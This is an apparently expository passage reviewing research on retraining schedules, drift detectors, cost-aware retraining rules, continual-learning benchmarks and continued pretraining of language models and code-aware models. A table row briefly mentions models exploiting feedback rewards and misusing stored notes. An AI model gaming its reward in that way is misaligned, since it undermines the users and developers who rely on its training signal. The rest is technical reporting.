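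The study replayed about 1.1 million transactions from 5.6 years through 16 ways of timing retrains, with and without the delays. It measured quality by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guessing. This measure suits data where one outcome is much more common than the other. The best rule reached 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. The difference is small, but at this bank 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions. According to Simonetto and colleagues, leaving out the delays overstates the potential benefit of drift detectors by up to 40%.

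The delays also changed the strongest rule from a detector called Page-Hinkley to another called HDDM-W. Some settings that had offered the best quality for their number of retrains no longer did. A company choosing a detector from a published comparison that doesn't include delays may therefore pick the wrong one.

The better kind of rule depended on how many times the bank was willing to retrain. Schedules were best for up to seven retrains over the whole period, and neither schedules nor detectors had a clear advantage between seven and 22. Above 22, detectors that monitor errors reached the same quality as schedules with fewer retrains. One of them, HDDM-W, did better with 32 retrains than the best schedule did with 136. These results qualify Dasari's preference for schedules. Simonetto and colleagues had tuned each detector on earlier data with the delays included, and they set no limit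 on retrains that false alarms could use up.

The same study also used a popular dataset of Australian electricity prices, where the task is to predict whether the price will go up or down. With the bank's delays, no rule did better than keeping the original model. By the time a replacement was ready, its training data was more than five weeks old.

### Rules that count the costs

Neither an error threshold nor a detector like ADWIN takes the price of a retrain into account. An early system that did was Continuum, a platform for updating models built with different software. Tian, Yu and Wang (2018), in *Continuum*, measure freshness by how long each new record waits before a model has learned from it. They found that training time grows in a straight line with the number of new records, plus a fixed amount β for starting an update at all. The user chooses a weight w, which states how much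 waiting a unit of training time is worth. The goal is to keep this sum low:

total waiting time + w × total training time

Continuum repeatedly calculates how much waiting an extra update in the recent past would have prevented. Suppose a burst of records arrived at noon and no update has run since. An update just after noon would have prevented all of their waiting, which grows every minute. Once the preventable waiting exceeds wβ, the fixed penalty for an extra update, Continuum starts one. Although this update comes later than ideal, Tian and colleagues show that the combined penalty for waiting and updating is never more than twice the minimum achievable with full knowledge of future arrivals. In simulations, it was at most 1.26 times that minimum on average.

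They compared the rule with periodic updates on 15-minute recordings from three applications: topic tracking on Twitter, friend recommendations and ad clicks. For the same waiting time, the rule needed 19% less training time on average and up to 32% less. The savings came from bursts and lulls in the data, so a company with steady traffic would gain less. The rule also treats every new record as equally useful, whether or not anything has changed.

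*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) takes users' queries into account when deciding whether to retrain. In its example, a real-estate firm's model prices all kinds of homes, but customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio apartments change and those of mansions do not, a drift detector will trigger retraining that doesn't help these customers. The paper's method, CARA, therefore weights the model's errors on new data by how closely that data resembles current queries. One version retrains when the resulting staleness cost exceeds a threshold chosen to minimize total cost on past data.

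CARA judges the present state of the model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, argue that the decision depends on the future, because a retrain pays off only over the following weeks and nobody knows how quickly the new model will age. They write the cost over a series of periods as:

cost = α × (number of retrains) + sum of the error rates in all periods

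The factor α is the cost of a retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. For example, if a company makes 10,000 predictions a week, each mistake costs $5 and a retrain costs $5,000, then α = 5,000/50,000 = 0.1 for a period of one week.

The method starts from a handful of past models and their error rates on later data. A simple regression uses these to forecast the error rate of each present or future model in each coming period, and the uncertainty of that forecast. The method then calculates one range of possible total costs for retraining now and another for keeping the current model. It compares the 95th percentile of each range, a deliberately pessimistic figure, and picks the option with the lower figure.

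Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of retrains, which a team can calculate before building anything. If training on one more period of data changes the error rate in any period by at most L, the best plan over T periods includes at most T − √(α/L) retrains. With T = 10, L = 0.01 and α = 1, the limit is zero, so the team does not need to retrain. Like the simple formula above, this limit uses the square root of a cost divided by a rate of change, but it does not require staleness to grow steadily.

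They tested the method on five real and two synthetic datasets, over a range of α values. It had the lowest overall cost on six of the seven, though sometimes by a very small margin. CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. On the electricity data, the method adjusted how often it retrained to the cost of retraining. When that cost was low (α = 0.1), it retrained 2.5 times on average and had a total cost of 2.24, compared with 2.47 for one version of ADWIN. When it was high (α = 0.9), the method almost never retrained and had a total cost of 2.69, compared with 3.27. ADWIN retrained once on average in both cases, because it can't take α into account. A planner with perfect foresight would have retrained 5.6 times at α = 0.1 and had a total cost of 1.93, so better forecasts could still lower the cost considerably.

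Katz also found that cost-aware triggers did better, in simulations with a small statistical model. A second copy of the model keeps learning in the background, and the trigger fires when the copy has moved unusually far from the model in use. The combined cost of retraining and poor predictions was lower than with a tuned schedule in all 72 settings with drift, by about a third on average. When retraining was very cheap, it was lower in only 48 of the 72.

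These results look like the reverse of Dasari's, but the two studies tested their triggers under very different conditions. Katz tuned both the trigger and the schedule to minimize total cost on trial streams and did not limit the number of retrains. Because the background copy has to train constantly, the trigger would in practice reduce checks and releases more than computing. That suits a bank with a four-week approval process better than a company whose main expense is processors.

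### What detection scores leave out

Research on drift detectors usually scores the alarms themselves. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compare ten detectors on 16 datasets with known drift points and combine three measures into one score:

score = (share of drifts found) × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − average delay / longest delay allowed)

A detector scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48 if it finds 8 of 10 drifts, one in five of its alarms is false, and its average delay is a quarter of the maximum. The formula leaves out retraining cost and how well the model predicts after the alarm. Iovine and colleagues did this deliberately, to study detectors separately from the models they monitor. They have a good reason, because in one of their tests a detector called DDM had the best score on an older measure when it monitored one model and by far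 the worst when it monitored another.

Companies use drift detectors to get better predictions, but better detection does not always improve them. Vaquet and Hinder (2026) tested this link directly in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, using four kinds of synthetic data, with 500 streams of each kind and one abrupt change per stream. Their models learned from every example as it arrived, and each drift alarm reset the model to its untrained state.

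Detection clearly helped when the change reversed the labels. When the change was mild, even a perfect detector did about as well as no detector, and error was higher on streams where a real detector correctly found the drift than on streams where it missed it. Across 36 combinations of data, model and detector, more false alarms went with higher error in 26 and with lower error in only two. A full reset is a drastic response, and a company that retrains on its last 30 days of data would lose less from a false alarm, though it would still pay for the retrain.

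An alarm can also be correct even though no action is needed. Vaquet and Hinder cite earlier work on drift that only makes the labels noisier. The old model is then still the best one available, and updating it may make it worse. While looking for real data, Dasari found a related problem in a public set of card transactions for fraud detection. Between the first and second half of the data, 190 of 428 input features had clearly shifted, but the model's accuracy did not consistently fall. ADWIN still used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

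Dasari rejected three of the five candidate datasets, including that one, because they could not show differences between retraining rules. This was reasonable for the experiment, but it means the published results come from data on which an outdated model does badly. A company can't assume its own data are like that, but it can find out by replaying its records with the real delays and comparing any detector with a plain schedule that uses the same number of retrains.

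## What continual learning research assumes about memory and computing cost

Companies usually have plenty of old data and worry about the price of each update. Most continual-learning papers assume the opposite, that a model can train for as long as it needs but has access to few or no old examples. This assumption affects which methods perform best in published comparisons, and several studies have tested what happens without it.

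### The standard experiment

A typical experiment uses CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. The researcher divides the classes into ten groups of ten, called tasks, and trains one model on each task in turn. The researcher can train the model on a task's images many times, but can't use them once the next task begins. After each task, the researcher tests the model on all the classes so far, without giving it information about which task an image comes from.

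This version is called class-incremental learning. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library that runs 19 methods under the same rules, describes it as the hardest of three common versions. In task-incremental learning, the model receives the task number with each test image, so it only has to choose among ten classes. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the kind of image changes.

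Some methods may keep a few old images in a memory buffer. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) notes that a common limit is 20 images per class, about 4% of the training data.

Papers usually report two scores. If A₁ is the model's accuracy after the first task, A₂ its accuracy on both tasks after the second, and so on up to task T, then:

last accuracy = A_T

average accuracy = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T) / T

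Suppose a model scores 90% after its first task. After the second, it scores 90% on the new classes and 40% on the old ones, so A₂ is 65%. The average accuracy is the mean of 90% and 65%, or 77.5%, which makes the 50-point drop on the old classes hard to see. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, a method's average accuracy rose by nine points while its last accuracy fell by two.

According to Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025), researchers chose this experiment because it is simple, transparent and easy to reproduce. Researchers still use it. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), for example, reports results on datasets of handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs, each split into parts.

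How researchers split data into tasks also affects how much forgetting an experiment finds. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate another whose weights drifted smoothly. They divided the same drift into more or fewer tasks while keeping total computing constant. When they used more tasks, the network did worse on the parts of the stream least like the final task and better on those most like it. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed the pattern of forgetting. This was a toy experiment with no method for reducing forgetting, and Korte and colleagues leave standard benchmarks to future work. But shoppers' tastes don't come divided into tasks, so a company can't tell which split in a paper matches its own data.

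### Four ways to limit forgetting

iCaRL, a well-known replay method from 2017, stores images that together represent their class well. It uses the network's internal description of each image, a list of numbers written φ(x). If μ is the average description of a class, iCaRL picks the k-th image to store, p_k, as the image x that minimizes:

‖ μ − (1/k) [ φ(x) + φ(p₁) + … + φ(p₍ₖ₋₁₎) ] ‖

The average of the stored images therefore stays close to the average of the whole class. iCaRL assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average.

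Penalty methods keep no old images and discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a term to the ordinary loss on the new data:

loss(θ) = loss on new data + λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier training, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old predictions depend on that weight. λ controls how much the old tasks count. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss if its F is 10, but only 0.001 if its F is 0.1, so training mostly changes the weights that matter less to the old predictions. The penalty in LinkedIn's ranking system works on the same principle. EWC stores no images, but it must store at least two extra numbers for every weight in the network.

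Distillation methods make the new model imitate the old one's predictions. In Learning without Forgetting (LwF), the old model first predicts labels for the new images, although it has never seen their classes. It might call a photograph of a bus 70% truck and 20% train. The new model learns the label "bus" from the same photograph while trying to preserve the old model's preferences among the old classes:

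loss = error on new labels + λ × (difference from the old model's predictions)

Other methods give each task its own parameters. After learning a task, PackNet removes the least useful weights, briefly retrains the rest and freezes them. Training on the next task changes only the removed weights, so it can't damage the frozen ones. But the free weights eventually run out, and PackNet needs a task label for each image to select the right set.

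These methods differ widely in memory use and training time, which accuracy results alone don't show. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares many of them on classifying radar signals. LwF needed about 30 MB of memory and replay methods about 35 MB. GEM, which checks each update against stored information about every earlier task, needed 183 MB. Most replay and penalty methods took 1.2 to 2 times as long as simply training on the new data, while GEM took up to ten times as long on some tasks.

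### Limited storage, unlimited computing

Verwimp and colleagues examined 77 continual-learning papers from four major conferences in 2022 and 2023 to count how often they limited memory and computation. They found the papers by searching titles for words such as "continual" and "forgetting". All but three of the papers limited the number of stored examples, and most of the 77 stored no raw examples. More than half never mentioned how much computation their methods used. Papers that did compare methods on computation often put the comparison in an appendix, and only a handful gave every method the same computing budget or tried to minimize computation.

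Nobody appears to have repeated the count since. Some recent papers, including the radar study, report how much computing their methods need, but the storage limit persists even where it saves almost no space. *SLE-FNO* (2026), which studies a type of network used to simulate physical systems, keeps about 10% of the old data, "following common practice". The buffer takes up 2.32 MB, and keeping all the old data would have taken roughly 20 MB, about as much as a few phone photographs.

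In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) compared Google's cloud prices for storage and computing, which were 2 cents a month per gigabyte and $3 an hour for a GPU. Storing ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, cost 66 cents a month, while training on it cost about $500. Verwimp and colleagues calculate that 63 years of storage would cost as much as one training run.

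That run consisted of a million training steps with a continual-learning method, and the ratio is far less extreme when training is cheaper. In the largest of Prabhu and colleagues' own experiments, storage cost about $10 a month and a run of 20 updates cost $35. At $1.75 per update, a company that updated its model every day would still spend more on computing than on storage, about $640 a year compared with $120.

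Limiting storage does not reliably limit computing either. *Ask and Remember* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about pictures and stores only old questions, without their images. This saves a lot of storage, but each training step takes as much computing as before. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, combines 16 new examples with 8 old ones in each training step. Replay therefore increases the number of examples per step by 50%, whether the buffer holds 1,800 samples, as in this study, or a million.

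### Replay under a fixed computing budget

Prabhu and colleagues then reversed the usual rules by letting each method store all the old data but limiting it to a fixed number of training steps for each new batch. All methods started from the same network, already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Two of the three data streams came from ImageNet2K, which adds 1.2 million images from another 1,000 classes. The new images arrived in 20 batches of 60,000, either in random order or with 50 new classes per batch. The third stream had real drift because it contained 580,000 photographs from Google Landmarks in the order people uploaded them.

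For each ImageNet2K batch, a method could take 400 steps with 1,500 images per step, or 600,000 images in total. By the fifth batch, the store held the original 1.2 million images and 300,000 new ones, so the method could train on:

(400 × 1,500) / (1,200,000 + 5 × 60,000) = 600,000 / 1,500,000 = 40%

By the last batch, the share had fallen to 25%. The landmark stream had a smaller budget of 100 steps per batch.

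The baseline was plain replay, which continues training the previous model on random samples from all the stored data. Prabhu and colleagues compared it with elaborate ways of choosing examples, with distillation, and with corrections to the network's last layer, which tends to favor new classes over old ones. They gave methods that needed more computation per step fewer steps, to keep total computation equal. A method that first scores candidate images to find the most useful ones got half the steps, and distillation got two-thirds.

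After more than 1,500 GPU-hours of experiments, they concluded that none of the methods beat the simple baseline. Compute-heavy methods of selecting examples did clearly worse than random sampling. The distillation results below are for one of the best of the four variants tested.

| Average accuracy | ImageNet2K, random order | ImageNet2K, new classes in turn | Google Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
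| Plain replay | 55.9% | 64.9% | 35.7% |
| Distillation | 54.9% | 64.0% | 26.4% |

The result held with the same total budget divided among 50 or 200 batches. It also held for smaller and larger budgets, but the gap changed. On the landmark stream, distillation ended 11.4 points behind with 40 steps per batch and 3.9 points behind with 400. Distillation may therefore still be useful to someone with a lot of computing power and little data.

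Sampling equally from every class requires no extra computation and beat uniform sampling by 2.5 points on the randomly ordered stream, so the claim that nothing beat uniform sampling is slightly too strong. Prabhu and colleagues then used class-balanced sampling as the baseline for their remaining comparisons, including those in the table.

They also seem to have given distillation too few steps. By their estimate, making predictions takes half as much compute as calculating the corrections to the weights. An ordinary step therefore takes three units of compute, and a distillation step takes four because the old model also has to make predictions. Distillation should have had 300 steps for every 400 of plain replay, but it got 267. The missing steps could explain part of the one-point gaps on ImageNet2K, but probably not much of the nine-point gap on the landmarks.

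The study mostly tested components of published systems one at a time, so some combination might do better, and it did not test weight penalties such as EWC. A reference model given the whole accumulated budget at every batch beat all the selection methods on the randomly ordered stream. Plain replay was the best use of a small budget, but it did not make up for having less computing.

### More memory and a common budget

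Cho and colleagues varied the size of the memory buffer on CIFAR-100, from the usual small allowance up to all the old data. They confirmed the strength of plain replay, which beat more elaborate methods with a fraction of the computation when the buffer was large. But they also found a new weakness. The large buffer made the model worse at learning new classes. If all ten tasks are the same size and the buffer keeps everything, only a tenth of the training images are new during the last task. The model already fits most of these images, so its weights barely change.

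Resetting the weights before each task made the network learn readily again, but it also erased the earlier training. Cho and colleagues instead reset only the weights that had contributed little to recent learning, and averaged the weights during training. This matched or beat leading methods with a third to a quarter of the computation. The method is similar to shrink and perturb and the other partial resets used to improve warm starts, which suggests that continual learning with ample storage has much the same problem as periodic retraining from a warm start.

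Another problem with published comparisons is that methods use very different amounts of memory. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) lists one method that needs 1.8 GB for ImageNet, and argues that comparing it with methods that store no examples is unfair. To address this problem, Li and colleagues' *LibContinual* sets a common budget in megabytes. The budget covers everything a method stores beyond the basic network, including images, copies of old models and extra parameters.

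The extra memory helped some methods far more than others. On CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images as CIFAR-100 but only ten classes, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91% with 100 MB. Another replay method reached only 82% with almost the same memory. But the whole CIFAR-10 training set takes up about 154 MB uncompressed, so a 100 MB budget is not much of a limit.

Methods built on large pretrained networks needed much less memory. RanPAC, which leaves such a network mostly unchanged and trains a small classifier on its outputs, reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 16 MB. On another image collection, raising its memory from 16 MB to 439 MB improved accuracy by only 1.2 points. The memory budget leaves out the pretrained network, which is much larger than the small networks other methods train from scratch. Leaving it out makes sense for a company that already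 runs such a network, but not for one choosing what to put on a small device.

Li and colleagues conclude that the field should measure accuracy per megabyte, and call large replay buffers a "brute-force" approach. At the storage price that Prabhu and colleagues quote, the 100 MB buffer would cost a fifth of a cent per month. The common budget makes memory comparisons fairer, but it does not equalize computing, which usually costs more.

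*LibContinual* also shows how much the standard experiment depends on training on the same images repeatedly. When each image appeared only once, in batches of ten, EWC scored 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, and iCaRL scored 43%. Several methods with pretrained networks stayed above 80%.

The way classes were grouped into tasks also affected results. Li and colleagues combined five image collections and compared using one collection per task with mixing classes from all five at random. Mixing the classes lowered RanPAC's last accuracy from 87% to 58%, while iCaRL's barely changed and another method's rose by 24 points. A ranking from one split may therefore be a poor guide to performance on data that arrive in a different pattern, which fits what Korte and colleagues found with their toy network.

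### Closing the stability gap

The stability gap is the temporary fall in accuracy on old classes when an update begins. It matters even if users never see it, because recovery takes training steps, and under a fixed compute budget accuracy may never fully recover.

Harun and Kanan tested two explanations with all the old data in storage. The first was that new classes start with very large errors, because the weights that recognize them begin at random values, and that these errors cause large corrections throughout the network. The second was that too much of the network is free to change.

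To reduce the initial errors, they set the starting weights for each new class to the average of the network's internal descriptions of its images, much like the class averages in iCaRL. They also softened the training labels so that the model could keep treating similar classes as similar. To limit changes to the network, they froze the last-layer weights of old classes and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices instead of most of the other weights.

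All four measures helped, and combining them helped most. Harun and Kanan measured the gap by comparing accuracy on old classes during an update with that of a joint model, one trained on all the data together:

stability gap = 1 − average of (accuracy during the update / accuracy of the joint model)

Over six orders of the classes, the average gap was 0.020 with plain replay and 0.001 with the combined method. In the main experiment, plain replay never got back to 99% of the joint model's accuracy on the old classes, while the combined method reached 100% within 260 steps in every session. Across all 1,365 classes, its final accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 70.7% for the joint model and 67.9% for plain replay.

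The combined method needed 16.7 times fewer weight updates than joint training and 18 times less training time. Much of this saving probably comes from continuing with an existing model, since plain replay had the same limit of 600 steps per session. Each session used 38,400 old examples, about 3% of the number of images in ImageNet. The four measures recovered most of the accuracy that plain replay loses under this step limit.

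The fix also works with limited storage. In a larger test with three million images, Harun and Kanan allowed methods to store only 24,000. Adding their measures to an existing replay method raised its accuracy from 44.7% to 56.0%, still well below the joint model's 65.4%.

### Reasons to keep the memory limit

Small devices are one reason to limit storage. A household robot may have to learn the layout of a home without a reliable internet connection. Verwimp and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that sent its maker sensitive images from people's homes, which is a good argument for training on the device.

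But such a device is also short of computing power and energy, so experiments that limit storage and allow unlimited training model only some of its limits. The buffer may not be the largest user of memory either. ResNet-18, which is common in these experiments, has 11.6 million weights, which take up about 46 MB at four bytes each. Replay methods that train it on CIFAR-100 often store 5,000 to 10,000 images, which take up about 15 to 31 MB. Training also needs memory for corrections to the weights and for intermediate results. In *Ask and Remember*, loading fewer images would have saved less than 5% of the GPU memory used.

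Privacy is a stronger reason to avoid storing old data. Li and colleagues point out that data rules often forbid companies to keep raw user data for long. Such a company can't use replay, however cheap storage is, so methods that keep no examples solve a real problem for it. Keeping only 20 images per class doesn't help, because a rule against keeping patients' scans applies to those 20 as well. Prabhu and colleagues add that the law or the user should decide which records to delete, whereas in replay experiments the algorithm decides.

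A realistic test would delete records by age. With a 30-day window like that of Meta's LEAP, the model could replay any record from the last 30 days but no older ones. The standard experiment is much harsher because it removes nearly all the data after every task.

Deleting training data doesn't remove what the model has learned from it. Prabhu and colleagues cite work that reconstructed many training images from a trained network alone. Verwimp and colleagues note that if a court or regulator orders a company to remove someone's data from a model, retraining from scratch may be the only reliable way to comply. A company can do this only if it has kept the rest of its data. If it has deleted everything, a method that is good at preventing forgetting makes the problem worse, because the model retains more of what it learned from that person's data.

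Researchers can also defend the memory limit as basic science. A brain can't store a complete recording of its past, and how a network could learn without one is an interesting question regardless of storage prices, which may also change. These are good replies to the complaint that the standard experiment is unrealistic, but they depend on the findings holding beyond that experiment. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they do, because many methods are competitive only in that setting and some seem designed for it.

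They give the example of recognizing facial expressions from 12 groups of muscles, each active or inactive. iCaRL needs an average image description for every class, and here it would have to treat each of the 2¹² = 4,096 combinations as a class. With 32 muscle groups, there would be 4.3 billion combinations, far more than the number of images in any likely dataset. The standard experiment always uses neatly separated classes, so a method can depend on them without anyone noticing.

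The memory limit is therefore reasonable in research on learning without records, or on cases where a device or legal rule actually prevents storage. It is a poor default in research meant to make companies' updates cheaper, which has to measure computation. Verwimp and colleagues note that the number of training steps is a fair measure only when all methods use the same network, and that counting parameters misses extra training altogether. Counting arithmetic operations is more general but can be hard to do accurately.

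### Whether retraining counts

Researchers disagree about whether periodic retraining is itself a kind of continual learning. Verwimp and colleagues treat retraining from scratch as the naive approach that continual learning should improve on. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) write about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Following earlier work, they call a problem continual if the best possible system would never stop learning. They argue that this applies to most deployed systems that still receive a reliable reward signal, because the world is too complex for any fixed set of behaviors to remain the best.

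The ride-hailing company Lyft, for example, began using a system in 2021 that learns from each match between a driver and a rider. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches that are possible next. The system reportedly brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue.

Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining can count as continual learning if the system itself triggers it. They exclude pipelines in which engineers decide when to retrain, because human knowledge then limits when and how the model changes. Airbnb's six-month schedule would not qualify by this standard. A system that used Regol and colleagues' forecasting method to time its retraining probably would, even if it kept all its data and started from random weights each time. LEAP is harder to classify because it retrains automatically every night, but on a schedule that engineers chose.

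Because this definition depends on who makes the decision and the standard experiment depends on which data remain, a system can be continual in one sense and not in the other. For a company, the more important question is whether to give up human control over updates. BGL BNP Paribas, for example, would have to abandon its 28 days of checks. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed model also becomes unsafe as the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version. The Lyft team itself said it was hard to trust an algorithm that can update on its own, and it ran extensive live experiments before releasing the system everywhere.

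There is little evidence that constant learning beats frequent retraining. The paper's chart of a continual learner staying ahead of a periodically retrained one is only an illustration. Its experiment, on a simulated pendulum with a rusting joint, compares a continual learner with a policy that stays fixed after training. Lyft's revenue figure doesn't show how much the company would have gained by retraining a similar model every few hours. Finding out whether constant learning is better would take a comparison in which both methods use the same amount of computation, like the one Prabhu and colleagues ran for replay.

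## Updating language models and coding agents

A large language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers pretrain it on a large collection of text, mostly web pages, then train it further to follow instructions and use tools. A coding agent adds software that lets the model read files, run commands and change a program. Both go out of date, as a click model does, because library maintainers rename functions and a company may reorganize half its code in a month.

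Retraining such a model every night, as Meta does with LEAP, would cost far too much. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each to train, and often far fewer. If a GPU completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million GPU-hours and cost roughly $200 million at the $3 an hour quoted in the previous section. A run a tenth of that size would still cost about $20 million.

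Access to old data is much less of a problem. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, has been online since 2007, and developers typically train on many or all of its snapshots together. They sometimes have to delete part of their data, but most of it remains available for the next training run.

Forgetting may also be milder in large language models. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers concentrated for years on small networks, while large pretrained ones forget much less. Developers train language models in several stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

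A language model can also use information that is not in its weights. If a developer pastes a library's new documentation into the prompt, the model can often write correct code for that library straight away.

### Four routes

| Route | What changes | Typical use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run | All weights, starting from random values | A new generation of models | Cost |
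| Continued pretraining | The weights of an existing model | Recent web pages | Forgetting |
| Further training on user feedback | The weights of an existing model | Habits that users like or dislike | Rewards that the model can exploit |
| Stored notes or retrieved documents | The text in the prompt | Facts about one person, company or codebase | Limited space, and a model that may misuse the notes |

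The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) also covers changes to the software around the model, such as changing the order in which an agent plans, edits and tests.

Frontier laboratories have said little about how they divide the work among these routes. Their recent disclosures concern pretraining and were meant for a debate about slowing AI development. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one unreleased model. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic followed two weeks later with the losses of Claude models since 2023. As 机器之心 reports, Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, so the company now produces new internal models every month or two. But loss curves don't show whether a run began from random weights or from an earlier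 model, so it remains unclear whether the laboratories mostly start again or continue.

### Ten years of web pages

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested continued pretraining on 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. The main models had 3 billion weights. Each model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then received 113 updates of equal size. The larger runs used 440 billion tokens in total, including the first month, with about 2.9 billion in each update. The team chose its settings using only the first ten months, since a developer in 2014 could not have tuned on pages from 2024.

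For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one roughly every two years, on all the snapshots available by then. For each month, they used the newest of these models available at the time. Training all seven took 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as the updated model took.

The methods differed mainly in their learning rates and in how much old data they replayed. Within each month, the learning rate falls from a peak to near zero. Some runs also lowered the peak from month to month, so that later updates changed the weights less. For replay, suppose each update has B tokens and gives a share α of them to the newest month, t. Then:

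tokens from the newest month = αB

tokens from each earlier month = (1 − α)B / (t − 1)

With α = 1/2, the last update used about 1.5 billion tokens from July 2024 and 13 million from each earlier month. An alternative rule gave every month an equal share, so the newest month made up less than 1% of the last update.

The table shows how much each method's loss exceeded that of the model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.02 means the model gave the correct next token a probability about 2% lower on average. In the last five rows, the test text dates from about the same time as the latest snapshot the updated model had seen.

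| Test text | New data only | Half old data | Half old data, falling peaks | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Web pages from the latest month | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
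| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.070 | 0.057 |

On general web pages, replay with falling peaks nearly matched the retrained models on earlier months and beat them on the latest month. The second result is unsurprising because the updated model was never more than a month behind, while a retrained one could be two years old. But the same method did worse than the retrained models on all four specialist tests.

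Replay helped on mathematics and on NumPy, a Python library from 1995, where old pages are still useful. It hurt on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and on PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016. Many of the replayed pages were older than PyTorch. Replay made little difference on Wikipedia facts, even those that had not changed, apparently because later snapshots repeat enough of this material for a model to learn it.

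Penalizing changes to the weights was not an adequate substitute for replay. Without any old data, EWC reduced the excess loss on earlier months from 0.082 to 0.055, and distillation with LwF did not reduce it. Plain replay was also hard to beat on image classifiers.

The 2.6-fold saving applies only if a developer needs an up-to-date model throughout the decade. The last of the seven retrained models was trained on only 220 billion tokens, half the total for the updated model, so a developer who needed a model only in July 2024 would have done better to train one from scratch. When Li and colleagues trained the updated model on 220 billion tokens in total, it did worse than the retrained series on earlier, current and future web pages.

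The final retrained model also scored higher on 22 general tests of knowledge and language, averaging 50.6 against 49.3 for the run with replay and falling learning-rate peaks. Part of this gap probably comes from starting with a model trained only on May 2013. That model scored 48.5, and further training on all the other months together raised its score only to 49.9.

### Following a changing codebase

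A codebase can change several times a day, and an answer that names last month's file is simply wrong. Sharma, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh*, trained models to answer a developer's question with the exact list of files to open. They compared three ways of keeping the answers current:

- A full refresh trains new add-on weights on the latest version of the code. The underlying language model stays the same, so this costs far less than a new pretraining run.
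- In-context updating leaves the weights alone and puts recent changes in the prompt, either as raw edits or as short English summaries.
- Incremental fine-tuning continues training the existing add-on weights on questions about changed files, mixed with older questions.

One experiment used Flask, a Python framework for building websites, and a model that was ten commits (saved sets of changes) out of date. The table gives the share of questions for which the model named exactly the right files.

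| Update | New code | Old code | Half new, half old |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 48% | 54% |
| Raw edits in the prompt | 88% | – | 67% |
| Summaries in the prompt | 79% | – | 63% |
| Fine-tuning, 96 new and 96 old examples | 29% | 13% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning, 96 new and 144 old examples | 83% | 48% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning, 96 new and 192 old examples | 96% | 48% | 75% |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the poor result in the fourth row to underfitting and forgetting, meaning that the model learned too little about the new code and lost some of what it already knew. But the next run, with the same number of new examples and only 48 more old ones, scored 83% on new code instead of 29%. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain so large a difference, so training may simply have failed in the poor run. The test of new code had only 24 questions, so each was worth about four percentage points.

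In a second experiment on Flask, fine-tuning worked without any old examples. The model started 200 commits behind the current code, and the aim was to update it to 100 commits behind. Fine-tuning only on new examples raised accuracy from 54.3% to 56.1% on old code and from 49.2% to 52.3% on new code. A full refresh reached 57.3% and 57.8%, so on new code fine-tuning achieved just over a third of the full refresh's gain.

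Better training questions may have mattered more than the choice between incremental training and a full refresh. The incremental model had trained on questions written from summaries of the edits. Using questions written from whole files instead raised its accuracy on new code to 64.3%, higher than the full refresh, but slightly lowered its accuracy on old code. If the two comparisons used the same test, the full refresh is not the upper limit assumed in the study.

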